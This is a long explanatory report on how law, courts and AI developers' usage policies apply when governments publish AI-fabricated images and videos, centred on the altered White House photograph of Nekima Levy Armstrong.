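The deployers' duty took effect on 2 August 2026. Amendments adopted that year gave providers of generators already on the market until 2 December to add their marks. Viktor Orbán's video of Ursula von der Leyen came out in April, before the duty applied, but its caption would probably have satisfied it.

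Deployers need not disclose a deepfake when the law authorises its use to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. This exception could cover a detective who uses a synthetic face to approach a suspect online, but it would be hard to apply to a press office that adds tears to a suspect's photograph after the arrest. For evidently satirical or artistic work, the publisher must still disclose the use of AI, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. A European government whose spokesman said "the memes will continue" might at best qualify for this less obtrusive form of disclosure.

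The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A defence ministry that built its own generator could claim this exclusion for a video of a burning oil terminal. The claim would be weaker if its press office used a commercial product.

Reposting may be the largest gap in the law. A deployer is someone who uses an AI system, and a minister who shares a stranger's deepfake has arguably not used one. If courts accept that reading, Trump's remark that "somebody did it in fun" would work as a legal defence in Europe. A ministry that commissions a deepfake from a contractor should find that defence harder to use, since the contractor works on its instructions.

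National market surveillance authorities enforce Article 50 of the EU AI Act. The Act requires them to act independently and allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides how far these fines apply to its own public bodies, so a government can exempt its ministries from fines, though they must still comply with Article 50. The European Data Protection Supervisor can fine the EU's own institutions up to €750,000.

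European regulators have punished their own governments under similar laws. The Dutch data protection authority fined the country's tax administration €2.75 million in 2021 and €3.7 million in 2022. A tax office's misuse of records is less politically sensitive than a prime minister's video, but the fines show that an independent regulator with the power to punish its government will sometimes use it. A regulator whose head depends on the prime minister for reappointment may be less willing to do so.

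### China, India and California

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. Companies that offer AI tools must add a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must look for the hidden label and tell viewers that a post is AI-generated, possibly AI-generated or suspected of being AI-generated, depending on the evidence. Users must declare synthetic content when they post it, and no organisation or individual may maliciously remove or conceal a label.

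The measures contain no exemption for state bodies, so a police bureau that posts a synthetic video has to declare it like anyone else. The Cyberspace Administration of China enforces the measures with the police and two other agencies. Because it answers to the Communist Party leadership, it is very unlikely to correct the leadership, though it might well discipline a county office whose fake embarrassed the authorities.

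India's rules, in force since 20 February 2026, place nearly all the duties on online services. Companies that provide AI tools must label realistic synthetic media and attach lasting metadata. Large social media platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic, check the answer by technical means and label the upload if it is synthetic. The rules don't exempt ministries, but a ministry that lies to a platform faces mainly the platform's own penalties.

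A platform that knowingly neglects these duties can lose its legal immunity for what users post, so it has a strong reason to label an ordinary user's deepfake. It has less reason to label a minister's, because doing so could provoke the government officials who can order it to remove content within three hours.

California's AI Transparency Act applies to companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users. Since 2 August 2026 they have had to offer a free detection tool, embed hidden provenance data and give users the option of a visible label. The attorney general, city attorneys and county counsels can seek $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. The attorney general has some independence from the governor because Californians elect the two separately.

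This independence matters little for official fabrications, because the Act places no duty on the person who publishes a picture. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in 2024, and it did not apply when his press office posted an AI video attacking Vance a year later. From January 2027, large platforms will have to show users any standard provenance data they find in a file, and they may not knowingly remove it. This could help viewers when officials carelessly post a file that still contains the data, but not when the file never had any.

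### Government speech and public money in the United States

The First Amendment limits how the government regulates other people's speech, but under the government speech doctrine it does not require the government to be neutral in its own. The Supreme Court relied on this doctrine in 2009, when it let a Utah city choose which monuments to accept for a public park. The doctrine makes sense, since a health department that campaigned against smoking would otherwise have to give tobacco companies equal time. It also means that a citizen cannot use the Free Speech Clause to challenge an official post merely because it is false, and the usual remedy is to vote for someone else.

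Congress could still require federal agencies to label synthetic media, because the doctrine does not cover rules that one branch of government sets for another. Applying such a law to the president's own account would raise harder separation-of-powers questions.

The closest existing rule is a clause in Congress's annual spending laws that bars federal offices from using appropriated funds for unauthorised "publicity or propaganda" within the United States. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, has interpreted the ban as covering self-aggrandisement, purely partisan material and covert propaganda.

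GAO considers propaganda covert when it conceals the government's role. In 2004 it found that the agency in charge of Medicare had broken the ban on covert propaganda by sending television stations ready-made news segments that did not tell viewers the government had produced them. The White House's picture of Levy Armstrong would not count as covert because it appeared under the White House's name. The ban is therefore more likely to apply to a truthful film that hides its government source than to a false picture the government publishes openly.

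GAO also cannot punish anyone. It publishes a legal opinion, and the agency may then have to report the illegal spending to Congress and the president. The Justice Department can disagree, as it did in 2005, when it told agencies they could keep distributing unattributed news segments if the segments were purely informational.

Courts have more power, and they used it before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. CBS News' *Trump administration ordered to cancel taxpayer-funded TV ads* reports that the Department of Homeland Security supplied $20 million for advertisements promoting Trump. On 11 October, Judge Jennifer Rochon in New York ordered the government to cancel those that had not yet aired. Political Wire's *Judge Blocks Trump From Using Taxpayer Funds for TV Ads* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that a second judge, in Washington, imposed another block on 28 October.

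The watchdog Common Cause, one of the groups that had sued, also asked Rochon to order the removal of more than a dozen videos from the administration's own accounts (Mollman, 2026, *Biden-appointed judge blocks Trump ads days before midterms*). On 30 October, Rochon ordered three of them removed from government websites and social media accounts. In one, Trump told viewers that a Democratic victory would bring an economic depression and a Republican one would put $5,000 in each of their pockets. The government's lawyer said the administration was lawfully communicating the president's policies. Rochon called the three videos "purely partisan" but left the others up, noting that the president's office may explain its policies and answer critics.

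These orders show that an American judge will make an official account take down a video, and can do so within days. But Rochon was ruling on partisanship, and a video can be partisan without being false. The picture of Levy Armstrong labeled her a "far-left agitator" but contained no appeal to vote. The Kharg Island video did not mention an election either, and Vance said it was a message to Iran, whereas the ban covers propaganda within the United States. A ruling like Rochon's would probably have left both online. They also involved much less public money. Altering a photograph takes a few minutes of an employee's paid time, which may not be enough to persuade a judge to step in.

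| Rule | Does it bind a government that publishes a fabrication? | Enforcer | Would the enforcer act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Yes, if the government used the AI system | National authorities; the Data Protection Supervisor for EU bodies | Plausibly, but states can spare their ministries the fines |
| China's labelling measures | Yes, as a user | Cyberspace Administration, police and other agencies | Perhaps against a local office |
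| India's 2026 rules | Only by requiring a declaration to large platforms | The IT ministry and the courts, through platforms' immunity | Unlikely |
| California's AI Transparency Act | No | Attorney general and local government lawyers | Only against companies |
| US ban on propaganda spending | Yes, but mainly if the item is partisan or hides its source | GAO and the courts | GAO can only report; judges have ordered removal |
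| US libel law | Hardly ever, for federal officials acting in their jobs | The injured person | A judge would usually have to dismiss the claim |
| Limits on prosecutors' statements | Prosecutors, and to some extent those assisting them | Judges and professional disciplinary bodies | Yes, but probably not against a press office |

### What Levy Armstrong could do

Levy Armstrong first responded to the picture by publishing her own video of the arrest, the day after the White House's post (Brook and Raza, 2026, *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images*). Her lawyer, Jordan Kushner, called the picture "outrageous defamation" (Star Tribune, *White House posted altered photo depicting activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying*).

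If a private person had posted the altered photograph, she could have sued for libel. She would have had to show that the false tears, beside an accusation of "orchestrating church riots", damaged her reputation, which is debatable because crying is not shameful. As a well-known activist, she would probably also have had to prove that the publisher knew the picture was false or didn't care whether it was. That is normally the hardest part of an American libel case, but it might have been the easiest here because whoever altered the photograph knew it was false.

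But the White House is part of the federal government, which nobody can sue for damages without its consent. The Federal Tort Claims Act gives that consent for many kinds of wrongdoing, but not for any claim "arising out of" libel or slander. Suing the employee who posted the picture would not help if the employee was doing the job at the time, because the government would take the employee's place as defendant and the exclusion would then defeat the claim. Even Vance's repost would probably have this protection if a court considered it part of his work as vice president.

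Posts on a leader's personal account could be more open to legal challenge. When Karoline Leavitt defended the "medbeds" video, she said it was the president's social media. An author can be sued like anyone else over a truly personal post but has immunity for an official one, though the spending ban may then apply. A White House lawyer would therefore want to call the account official in a libel case and personal in a spending case.

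A constitutional claim would probably fail too. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), police in Kentucky had put a man's name and photograph on a flyer of "active shoplifters", although no court had convicted him. The Supreme Court held that harm to reputation alone does not violate the right to due process. Levy Armstrong could argue that she also faced a prosecution, but the Court has since become very reluctant to allow new kinds of damages claims against federal officials. So she probably could not successfully sue the White House, a question Gizmodo's *Can You Sue the White House Over an AI Deepfake?* raised soon after the arrest. She also could not easily sue X, because federal law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

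### The picture in the criminal case

A defendant has protections that an ordinary target of ridicule lacks. Most federal courts bar prosecutors from making out-of-court remarks that could prejudice potential jurors, according to a New York Times article quoted by EFF. Anna Bower, an editor at the legal publication Lawfare, suggested that the picture of Levy Armstrong, who was awaiting trial, could count as a "prejudicial extrajudicial statement". In July 2025, according to Common Dreams, the White House had also altered the official photograph of Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman, to make him appear to cry, but he was not awaiting trial.

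Rules for prosecutors are hard to apply to the altered photograph because no prosecutor posted it. Justice Department rules bar the department's staff from releasing photographs of a defendant unless this serves a law enforcement purpose. But Kristi Noem, who posted the original, ran a different department, and the White House press office is part of neither. Professional rules also require prosecutors to take reasonable care that people assisting them do not make prejudicial statements. A court would have to stretch this duty to cover the president's communications staff, whom a prosecutor in Minnesota cannot control.

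The department's rules clearly applied to Pam Bondi, then the attorney general. She announced the arrest on social media, writing that Levy Armstrong "allegedly played a key role" in a "coordinated attack" on the church, according to Raw Story's *'Vindictive' DOJ cases in peril* (2026). The word "allegedly" makes her announcement easier to defend than the picture, although the rules apply more directly to the announcement.

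A judge could protect the trial without deciding whether anyone broke a rule, for example by asking potential jurors whether they had seen the picture and excusing those it had influenced. Ron Kuby, one of the defence lawyers The Intercept consulted, said he would work hard to make sure the picture "wasn't repeated". This is realistic because judges can restrict what the parties say before a trial.

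Levy Armstrong's lawyers cited the picture in their February motion to loosen her release conditions, which required her to seek permission before travelling to other states or countries. Raw Story's *White House shamed in court for using deep fake* quotes their main argument, that the court had imposed no such restrictions on co-defendants released on 30 January. The lawyers suggested that the government's bad faith, including the altered picture, might have influenced that more lenient decision. They did not ask the court to order the picture removed or to punish the White House, and press coverage mentions no ruling on it.

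The larger dispute is about why the government brought the case. On 31 August, most of the more than 30 defendants asked the court to dismiss it as selective and vindictive. A prosecution is vindictive if it punishes people for using a legal right, and defendants need objective evidence of that motive. Levy Armstrong told Democracy Now! that officials had "altered the facts, just as they altered my image".

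*Don Lemon's Motion to Dismiss the Superseding Indictment for Vindictive Prosecution* shows how official posts can serve as evidence. Lemon, a journalist who covered the protest, was arrested on the night of 29–30 January. The White House posted his picture with the words "When life gives you lemons". His lawyers cite the post, years of insults from Trump, and a warning that the head of the Justice Department's civil rights division gave hours after the protest. They ask the judge to dismiss the charges permanently, or at least to let them investigate the government's motives.

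The picture of Levy Armstrong could support the same argument, but only modestly, because it is evidence of the White House's attitude and the defence has to connect that attitude to the prosecutors. Jeffrey Lichtman, the other lawyer The Intercept consulted, thought the connection was clear because the White House controlled Bondi. Defendants also have evidence from the investigation itself, where a false statement under oath is far more damaging to a prosecution than a false picture on X. *Georgia Ellyse Fort's Motion to Dismiss Superseding Indictment for Vindictive Prosecution* (2026), filed for another journalist, alleges that an agent falsely swore in at least fifteen warrant applications that Fort had been chanting with the protesters, and that the government later admitted the error.

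Such motions rarely succeed, but judges sometimes accept the underlying complaint. Both journalists cite the case of Kilmar Abrego Garcia, who faced criminal charges after suing the government for wrongly sending him to El Salvador. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee wrote "That is the situation here" in its *Memorandum Opinion*, referring to an old warning about prosecutors who pick the person first and the crime second.

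Levy Armstrong's case was still in dispute on 10 November. Burris reports in *Prosecution of church protesters hits snag over anti-Christian allegations* that her latest filing concerned the indictment's account of her words in church. According to the indictment, she announced that "the time for judgment has come". A pastor had told the grand jury that she said judgment begins in the house of God, which he recognised as scripture. Ten months after the White House posted the picture, it had become a minor exhibit, and her lawyers were concentrating on what she had said.

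### When governments may deceive

The law of war permits much deception. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as lawful ruses. A synthetic video that misleads an enemy general about where an attack will come would probably qualify, as inflatable tanks did in the Second World War. Supporters can argue that such a video saves lives, because an army that surprises its enemy may need to kill fewer people.

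The same protocol forbids perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by abusing their trust in the protections of the law. An army could not draw opponents into an ambush with a fake video of its own soldiers surrendering or by fabricating a Red Cross convoy. Threats whose main aim is to spread terror among civilians are also unlawful.

One federal statute forbids covert action intended to influence public opinion or politics in the United States, and another bars the Pentagon from spending money on unauthorised domestic propaganda. But an action is covert only if the government hides its role, so the first statute, like GAO's test, doesn't cover a president who openly posts a fabrication.

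Whether a ruse is justified depends on who sees it. An enemy's commanders have no right to accurate information from the other side, but citizens need it to judge their own government. A decoy signal can reach the enemy alone, while a video on social media also reaches the government's own citizens.

In *Government Use of Deepfakes*, a 2024 report for the Washington think tank CSIS, Daniel Byman and two colleagues recommended that a democracy considering a deepfake weigh its goal, target and audience, how likely it is to work, what harm it could do, whether it is legal, and whether anyone could trace it to the government. They concluded that democracies should generally not use deepfakes, because exposure would damage their credibility, but that rare exceptions might deserve serious consideration.

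The Kharg Island video does well on one of these questions, since its target was a state at war with the United States. It does badly on most of the others because it could not fool Iran, reached the whole world, and might have caused panic among tanker crews or traders. The question of traceability fits an official post less well. Byman and colleagues treat being traced as a risk because they have secret operations in mind, but Trump put his name to the video. This helped it work as a threat, which needs a known author, but also made the damage to credibility certain.

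A secret deepfake aimed at a terrorist group would do better on most of the questions, but if exposed, it would add to the liar's dividend by making it easier to dismiss real evidence as fake. The officials who approve the operation benefit immediately, but much of the loss of trust falls on later governments.

### Rules that governments set for themselves

Internal rules can cover cases that statutes miss. Under the policy of Britain's Government Communication Service, official communicators may not use generative AI to create misleading content or to alter existing material in a way that changes its original meaning. This would forbid the edit to the Levy Armstrong photograph, whether or not it was labelled. The policy covers small changes to a face as well as entirely invented events, such as a battle.

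The United States began to move in a similar direction in 2023, when Joe Biden's executive order on AI called for guidance to federal agencies on labelling and authenticating the content they publish. Donald Trump could revoke the order without Congress, and did so on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term.

Byman and colleagues' questions would be most useful if the people answering them did not all work for the office that wants the deepfake. For secret operations, this could mean a review by diplomats, lawyers and intelligence officials, who would face different consequences if the deception were exposed. A press office needs a quicker process. It could refuse to publish any altered news photograph, keep the original of every picture it edits, and record who approved the change. An inspector general could then check a disputed picture in an hour without a watermark detector.

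These rules would mostly restrain junior staff and honest offices. They would have prevented few of Trump's posts, because a president can overrule the press office and dismiss many of the officials who might object. Records would still be useful afterward. If the White House had been required to log its edits and keep the log for Congress, Kushner could have asked the court for the name of whoever added the tears.

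## What AI developers forbid and how the rules apply to government customers

A government press office that has no reason to fear a lawsuit over a fabricated picture may still have broken its agreement with an AI company. Customers of commercial AI tools accept a usage policy, the developer's rules for what they may do with its products. Most leading developers' policies, applied literally, would forbid the altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong, and none has an explicit exception for official publicity. Enforcement is weaker than the rules. Companies mostly look for customers who hide their identity, and a company that disciplines a government may lose much more than one account.

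### Six policies compared

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November 2026. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, an automated record of policy changes. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) dates from December 2024. Adobe (2026) updated its guidelines in May, and xAI, now named SpaceXSI (2026), updated its policy in August. Midjourney, an image-generation company, has two sets of rules, its *Community Guidelines* and its *Terms of Service* (2026). Anthropic's Claude models mostly write text and code, so its rules matter more for captions, scripts and campaign plans than for photographs.

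| Developer | Deceptive images of real people | Political persuasion | Influence operations | Disclosure | Exceptions for governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No use of a likeness without consent if it could confuse authenticity | No campaigning or lobbying | No deceit, impersonation or election interference | No general duty to label pictures | Case by case; security and police work needs approval |
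| Anthropic | No misleading information about people or events | Permitted unless deceptive | Detailed ban on fake personas and hidden sponsors | Chatbots must identify themselves as AI | Contracts may adapt the rules |
| Google | No undisclosed impersonation "in order to deceive" | No general ban | No specific rule; general ban on deceptive actions | No passing off AI work as purely human "in order to deceive" | None specific; a general exception for public benefit |
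| Adobe | No deceptive content that could lead to real-world harm | No specific rule | No impersonation or schemes to inflate engagement | No removing Content Credentials | None stated |
| Midjourney | No deception; editing requires permission from people shown | No campaign images | No disinformation | No misleading viewers about a picture's nature or source | None stated |
| SpaceXSI | No deceptive impersonation or "false light" | No specific rule | No fake accounts | Users must be open about AI use and keep watermarks | None stated |

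The companies disagree most about political persuasion. OpenAI bans campaigning, which its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* define as producing or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The ban applies to every user, though a politician may still use ChatGPT to help draft a speech. Midjourney forbids campaign images altogether, which saves it from judging which ones are fair. Its founder, David Holz, said in 2024 that he did not "want to spend all of my time trying to police political speech", according to PBS's *AI image generator Midjourney blocks images of Biden and Trump*.

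Anthropic used to ban all campaign and lobbying content too. In September 2025 it narrowed the rule to deceptive or disruptive uses and the targeting of voters, after users complained that the ban hindered policy research and civic education (Anthropic, *Usage policy update*, 2025).

The narrower approach suits official fabrications better than a ban on campaigning, which can block content that is openly labelled as AI-generated while missing deceptive images. Viktor Orbán's video of Ursula von der Leyen would break Midjourney's ban on campaign images, although it was captioned as AI-generated. The Levy Armstrong picture was deceptive but would not break the ban, because it contained no appeal for votes.

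### The arrest photograph under each policy

Outsiders have not established which tool altered the photograph, so applying six companies' rules to it is hypothetical, although The New York Times produced nearly identical pictures with Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. The outcome depends on whether a rule concerns secrecy, falsity, harm, consent or the user's identity.

Rules about secrecy would not apply to the picture. Anthropic's ban on deceptive campaigns lists sockpuppets (accounts run under invented identities), networks of fake news outlets and hidden sponsorship, none of which the White House used.

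Rules against false content fit these fabrications much better. Anthropic forbids misleading information about a person or an event, and a picture that falsely shows a calm woman crying misleads viewers about both. SpaceXSI forbids portraying someone "in a false light", a phrase from American privacy law, and also requires users to be open about their use of AI. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* require business customers to follow the same policy.

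Four of Google's five rules on misleading content apply only to someone who acts "in order to deceive". White House officials called the picture a meme, so Google would have to decide whether to believe them. The rule against passing off AI content as human work would probably not apply anyway, because the White House did not say how the picture was made. Google could still act under its bans on "other deceptive actions" and on bullying or insulting others, which do not mention motive.

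Adobe's rule applies whenever harm could happen. Levy Armstrong's lawyer feared that the tears would prejudice jurors, which is a real-world harm in the ordinary sense. But Adobe would have to predict how jurors might react, and the two outside lawyers who spoke to The Intercept disagreed about how much the picture mattered.

OpenAI and Midjourney make consent decisive. OpenAI forbids using a person's photorealistic image without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity", and its *Usage policies* (2025), in force when the White House posted the picture, contained the same rule. Of the six, this rule is the best for such a case. It applies if Levy Armstrong did not consent and people could mistake the picture for a real photograph, without proof of what the press office intended or what jurors thought.

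Midjourney goes further and requires users to get permission from anyone who appears in a photograph they upload and edit. Without that permission, a user could not add the tears, but a newspaper also could not brighten a photograph of a minister on trial. Midjourney can hardly enforce such a broad rule consistently.

Who the user is matters mainly under OpenAI's rules, and it can make them stricter. National security and intelligence customers already needed OpenAI's approval in January 2026, and since November law enforcement customers have needed it too. A press officer who edits an arrest photograph is not doing police work in the usual sense, so the ordinary rules would probably apply. If the editing did count as police work, the office would have needed OpenAI's approval beforehand.

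The Kharg Island video used no one's likeness, so OpenAI's likeness rule would not apply and the company would have to rely on its general ban on deceit. Anthropic's rule, by contrast, explicitly mentions events.

Some of the policies also forbid far more than deception. Read literally, Google's ban on insulting others and Midjourney's ban on "offensive or inflammatory images" of public figures would rule out much of the world's political cartooning, though no company is likely to apply them that way. Broad rules leave most of the decision to whoever enforces them, and a government customer can expect that person to be careful in applying them.

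### How companies catch violations

Developers can block some requests before the tool produces anything, but Midjourney warns users that a request that gets past its automatic filters may still break the rules. Companies also monitor what customers do. Google's help page *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes how automated systems and human reviewers look for signs of misuse, including the use of someone's image without consent. Google notifies customers of confirmed violations and may restrict those who violate the policy repeatedly, though they can appeal. Anthropic may warn customers, slow their access or cut them off. Midjourney bans people who misuse its image editor and does not refund them.

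A filter that checks a single request cannot easily detect whether it belongs to a campaign, so investigators look for patterns across accounts. For example, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company banned and that probably originated in China. Users in both groups wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese and, because OpenAI does not offer its models in China, used VPNs to disguise their location.

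The first group asked ChatGPT for images and English comments that blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. They wanted the comments to sound as though Americans from various backgrounds had written them. Accounts that were probably fake posted the comments on X. The users also asked ChatGPT to polish their work reports, which described plans to build trustworthy personas on Facebook and keep backup accounts in case the platform caught them. OpenAI concluded that the users probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients.

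The second group produced comments and cartoons that attacked American tariffs. Its users asked for the cartoons to show Trump but not Xi Jinping, China's leader. One user described the accounts as a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. OpenAI thought the users had links to China's public security system but could not identify which institution was involved. Most of the posts it found from the two groups drew little or no response.

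OpenAI banned these users more for hiding who they were than for what they claimed. The data-centre posts linked to genuine news stories, and an American who made the same complaint under their own name would not have been running an influence operation. OpenAI also had a stake in both cases. The first campaign attacked the data centres its business needs, and accounts connected to the second spread false claims that ChatGPT had leaked users' data. OpenAI's findings can still be correct, but its stake is a reason to doubt that the cases it publishes are typical of the misuse it sees.

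Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers a wider range of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, a Russian-speaking espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and used AI to rebuild its malware whenever security software detected it. Another case involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it. Others involved fake dating apps and systems for monitoring dissidents. Anthropic writes that it disrupted the activity in every case and shared intelligence with the authorities where appropriate.

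Neither of OpenAI's two cases involves a government that posted under its own name. Anthropic's report lists "state propaganda institutions" among its actors, so working for a state does not protect a customer. But such an institution may publish openly, covertly or both, so its inclusion does not show that Anthropic has ever acted over something published openly. Anthropic also chose its most notable and novel cases, so a warning to an ordinary press office might never appear in such a report.

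OpenAI has acted against an American political project at least once, though the client involved had no power over the company. In January 2024 it cut off Delphi, a start-up that had built a chatbot imitating Congressman Dean Phillips for a group supporting his presidential campaign, according to The Verge's *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action*.

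A government press office would show few of the signs that exposed the Chinese accounts, because its staff log in from the expected country and don't need to pose as invented citizens. The company would have to detect misuse from the content itself, such as a request to add tears to a woman's face. But a film-maker might make the same request about a consenting actor, and the tool has no access to the caption or the account that will later publish the result.

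### Governments as customers

Most of these companies want the American government's business. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* reported in September 2025 that xAI was offering Grok to federal agencies for less than the $1 a year that OpenAI charged them for ChatGPT. Anthropic, Google and Meta had also made deals. At those prices, a company that bans an agency loses almost no income from that deal, but it risks much more in future contracts and in its relations with the officials who regulate it.

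The Department of Homeland Security's inventory lists an estimated 100 to 1,000 licences for Google's Veo 3 and Adobe's Firefly in an entry about public affairs material. Staff use Veo 3 through Flow, a Google tool for making whole films with dialogue and background noise. According to Government Technology, the inventory was the first concrete evidence that the department used such generators for material it shares with the public.

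A licence shows that staff could have used a tool, but not that they used it for a particular post. The video may contain no AI, or a contractor or supporter may have made it with other software. The estimate counts only licences, not videos. To connect a post to a tool, an investigator needs a mark that has survived uploading, or a record from the company or the office that made the post.

The Levy Armstrong case shows how easily an outsider could draw the wrong conclusion from the Department of Homeland Security's inventory. The department's head posted the genuine photograph and the White House posted the altered one, so the inventory provides no evidence of how the fake was made. Google and Adobe could search their records for signs that a department had used their tools for a disputed post, but neither immediately answered questions about the inventory.

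Some of the pressure on the companies comes from their own employees. After the shooting of Alex Pretti on 24 January 2026, more than 140 current and former Google workers and more than 30 from Adobe urged the companies to take a position against ICE. Google's leaders had made no statement in response by the time the inventory came out a few days later.

### Anthropic's terms for governments

Of the six companies, only OpenAI and Anthropic address government customers in their policies. Anthropic may agree to contracts that adapt its restrictions to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities" if it considers the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate.

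Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, a help page online in December 2025, lists what the company considers when deciding whether to grant a government agency an exception: whether its models suit the task, what the law lets the agency do, what safeguards exist, whether the agency will keep talking to Anthropic, and how much independent and democratic oversight the agency faces. In the page's one example, selected agencies may use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, but all other restrictions remain, including the ban on "disinformation campaigns".

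Readers disagree about whether that sentence is a promise. Sceptics point out that it follows the words "for example", so they read it as describing one arrangement that keeps the ban, while other contracts that the public cannot see might drop it. Defenders reply that the sentence plainly lists prohibitions that survive any exception, and that Anthropic's willingness to compromise on some things is no evidence that it would help with disinformation.

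The defenders' reading is more natural, and no public evidence shows that Anthropic has ever sold a government the right to deceive people. But the sceptics are right that the wording could allow such a deal. The current policy does not repeat the assurance next to its provision for government contracts, and a help page is easier to change than a contract. Even on the defenders' reading, the ban may not cover a single altered photograph, since a press office could argue that one image is not a campaign.

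### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In later negotiations, the company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance within the United States, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the government designated it a supply-chain risk in February 2026. The designation restricts the military's use of Claude and bars defence contractors from using it in their work for the Pentagon.

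The dispute was about surveillance and autonomous weapons, not disinformation or official images. In a public statement, Anthropic called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values" and argued that today's technology cannot safely support some uses.

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate legal provisions, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering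 further review.

The majority accepted that the Pentagon had reason to fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to block uses the department considered authorised. A company considering cutting off a government press office now has to consider that the government might treat its refusal as a security problem. The comparison with the Pentagon is imperfect, because a press office that loses an image generator cannot easily claim that lives depend on it.

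OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement on 27 February. *Our agreement with the Department of War*, which uses the administration's name for the Defense Department, sets out three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. None of them concerns false images or disinformation, though this does not mean OpenAI permits either. The companies and the Pentagon have focused their public argument on other dangers.

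### Options for rules that cover governments

A single rule for every user would be the simplest reform. On paper, Midjourney and SpaceXSI already have one. Governments can lawfully do some things that private customers may not, such as giving an undercover detective a synthetic face. That is a good reason to make exceptions for secret work, but not to exempt a press office. A company could negotiate separate terms with agencies for intelligence analysis and still apply its ordinary rules to everything they publish. The difficult case would be a public post that the government describes as a military ruse, which is roughly how Vice President Vance defended the Kharg Island video.

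Developers could go further and ban realistic false depictions of real people and events. This would cover the arrest photograph and the Kharg video, regardless of motive. It would also cover historical reconstructions and training films for firefighters, so developers would need to exempt those that carry a clear notice.

The ban would be easier to enforce against altered photographs than against invented events. A user who wants tears added to a picture of a woman with a neutral expression has to upload the original, so the tool can use it to identify the alteration. But if a user asks for a video of a burning oil terminal, the tool cannot determine whether the terminal is on fire that night, or whether the caption will describe the video as real.

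Marks that customers cannot switch off would avoid these judgements, because the tool would mark everything. Google already adds its SynthID watermark without asking the user. Adobe relies partly on a rule about removing its Content Credentials. In *Question about Content Credentials in Adobe Firefly*, Kyle_90 (2023) asked about losing the credentials by accident. An Adobe community manager replied that the company wants to stop people from deliberately removing them to mislead others, but does not prohibit editing tools that happen to drop them. A press office could therefore lose the mark through ordinary editing without breaking the rule.

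The objection to permanent marks is that they treat every use of AI alike. If a ministry uses AI to sharpen a genuine photograph of a massacre, the mark gives the perpetrators an excuse to call the photograph fake. Security agencies would also want unmarked output for lawful deception, and might call a fixed restriction a threat to their work, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. A developer would be in a stronger position if the contract disclosed the mark from the start.

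Companies could also publicly report governments' violations, as they already do for covert operations. OpenAI named China as the likely origin of the accounts it banned in June, although it could not identify the second group's institution. It has not made a similar commitment to report violations by its government partners. In its principles for national security work, OpenAI expects decisions about individual uses to form a kind of "case law", but it promises to share those precedents with "the company", not with the public.

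Governments would object that public disclosure violates customer confidentiality, and a company might wrongly accuse a ministry because of a faulty detector. Companies would also be tempted to expose foreign rivals more readily than their own government. One compromise is to report confirmed violations to a legislature or an inspector general, who could demand the records. Publishing only yearly totals would be safer still. If a company disclosed that it had warned three government customers about misleading images, journalists would at least have something specific to ask about.

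Contract terms are the most precise option. A contract could make a press office's internal rules, such as a ban on altering news photographs, binding and let the company suspend the account after a breach. The objection is that outsiders cannot check what the parties agreed or whether they keep to it. The Intercept (2026) raised this objection to OpenAI's Pentagon deal, telling readers not to "expect any proof" that the deal's limits would hold.

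Vague wording is a further problem. OpenAI's agreement rules out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans "consistent with applicable laws", and EFF objected that the government has long interpreted those laws loosely and fought court review of its interpretation. A term that forbade only "unlawful deception" would have the same weakness, since American law forbids so little official deception. Secrecy is easier to fix here than in military contracts, because a clause about pictures that an agency intends to publish reveals nothing useful to an enemy. The parties could therefore make the clause public.

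### Whether companies should overrule elected governments

A more basic objection to all of these options is that private companies should not decide what an elected government may do. OpenAI makes a version of this argument in its principles, writing that accountable democratic institutions should decide how governments use AI, not "a small group of private actors", and that nobody elected OpenAI. Voters cannot remove the head of a software company as they can a president. If a few developers supplied every useful image tool, their rules could in effect limit what governments can show the public, including things that are true.

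The argument is strong when the disagreement is about policy, but much weaker when it is about fact. A company would be abusing its position if it blocked a government's posters because it disliked that government's immigration laws. But winning an election gave Trump authority over immigration enforcement, not the authority to decide whether Levy Armstrong had cried. If a developer declines to add the tears, the White House can still publish the real photograph, criticise her in words or find another tool.

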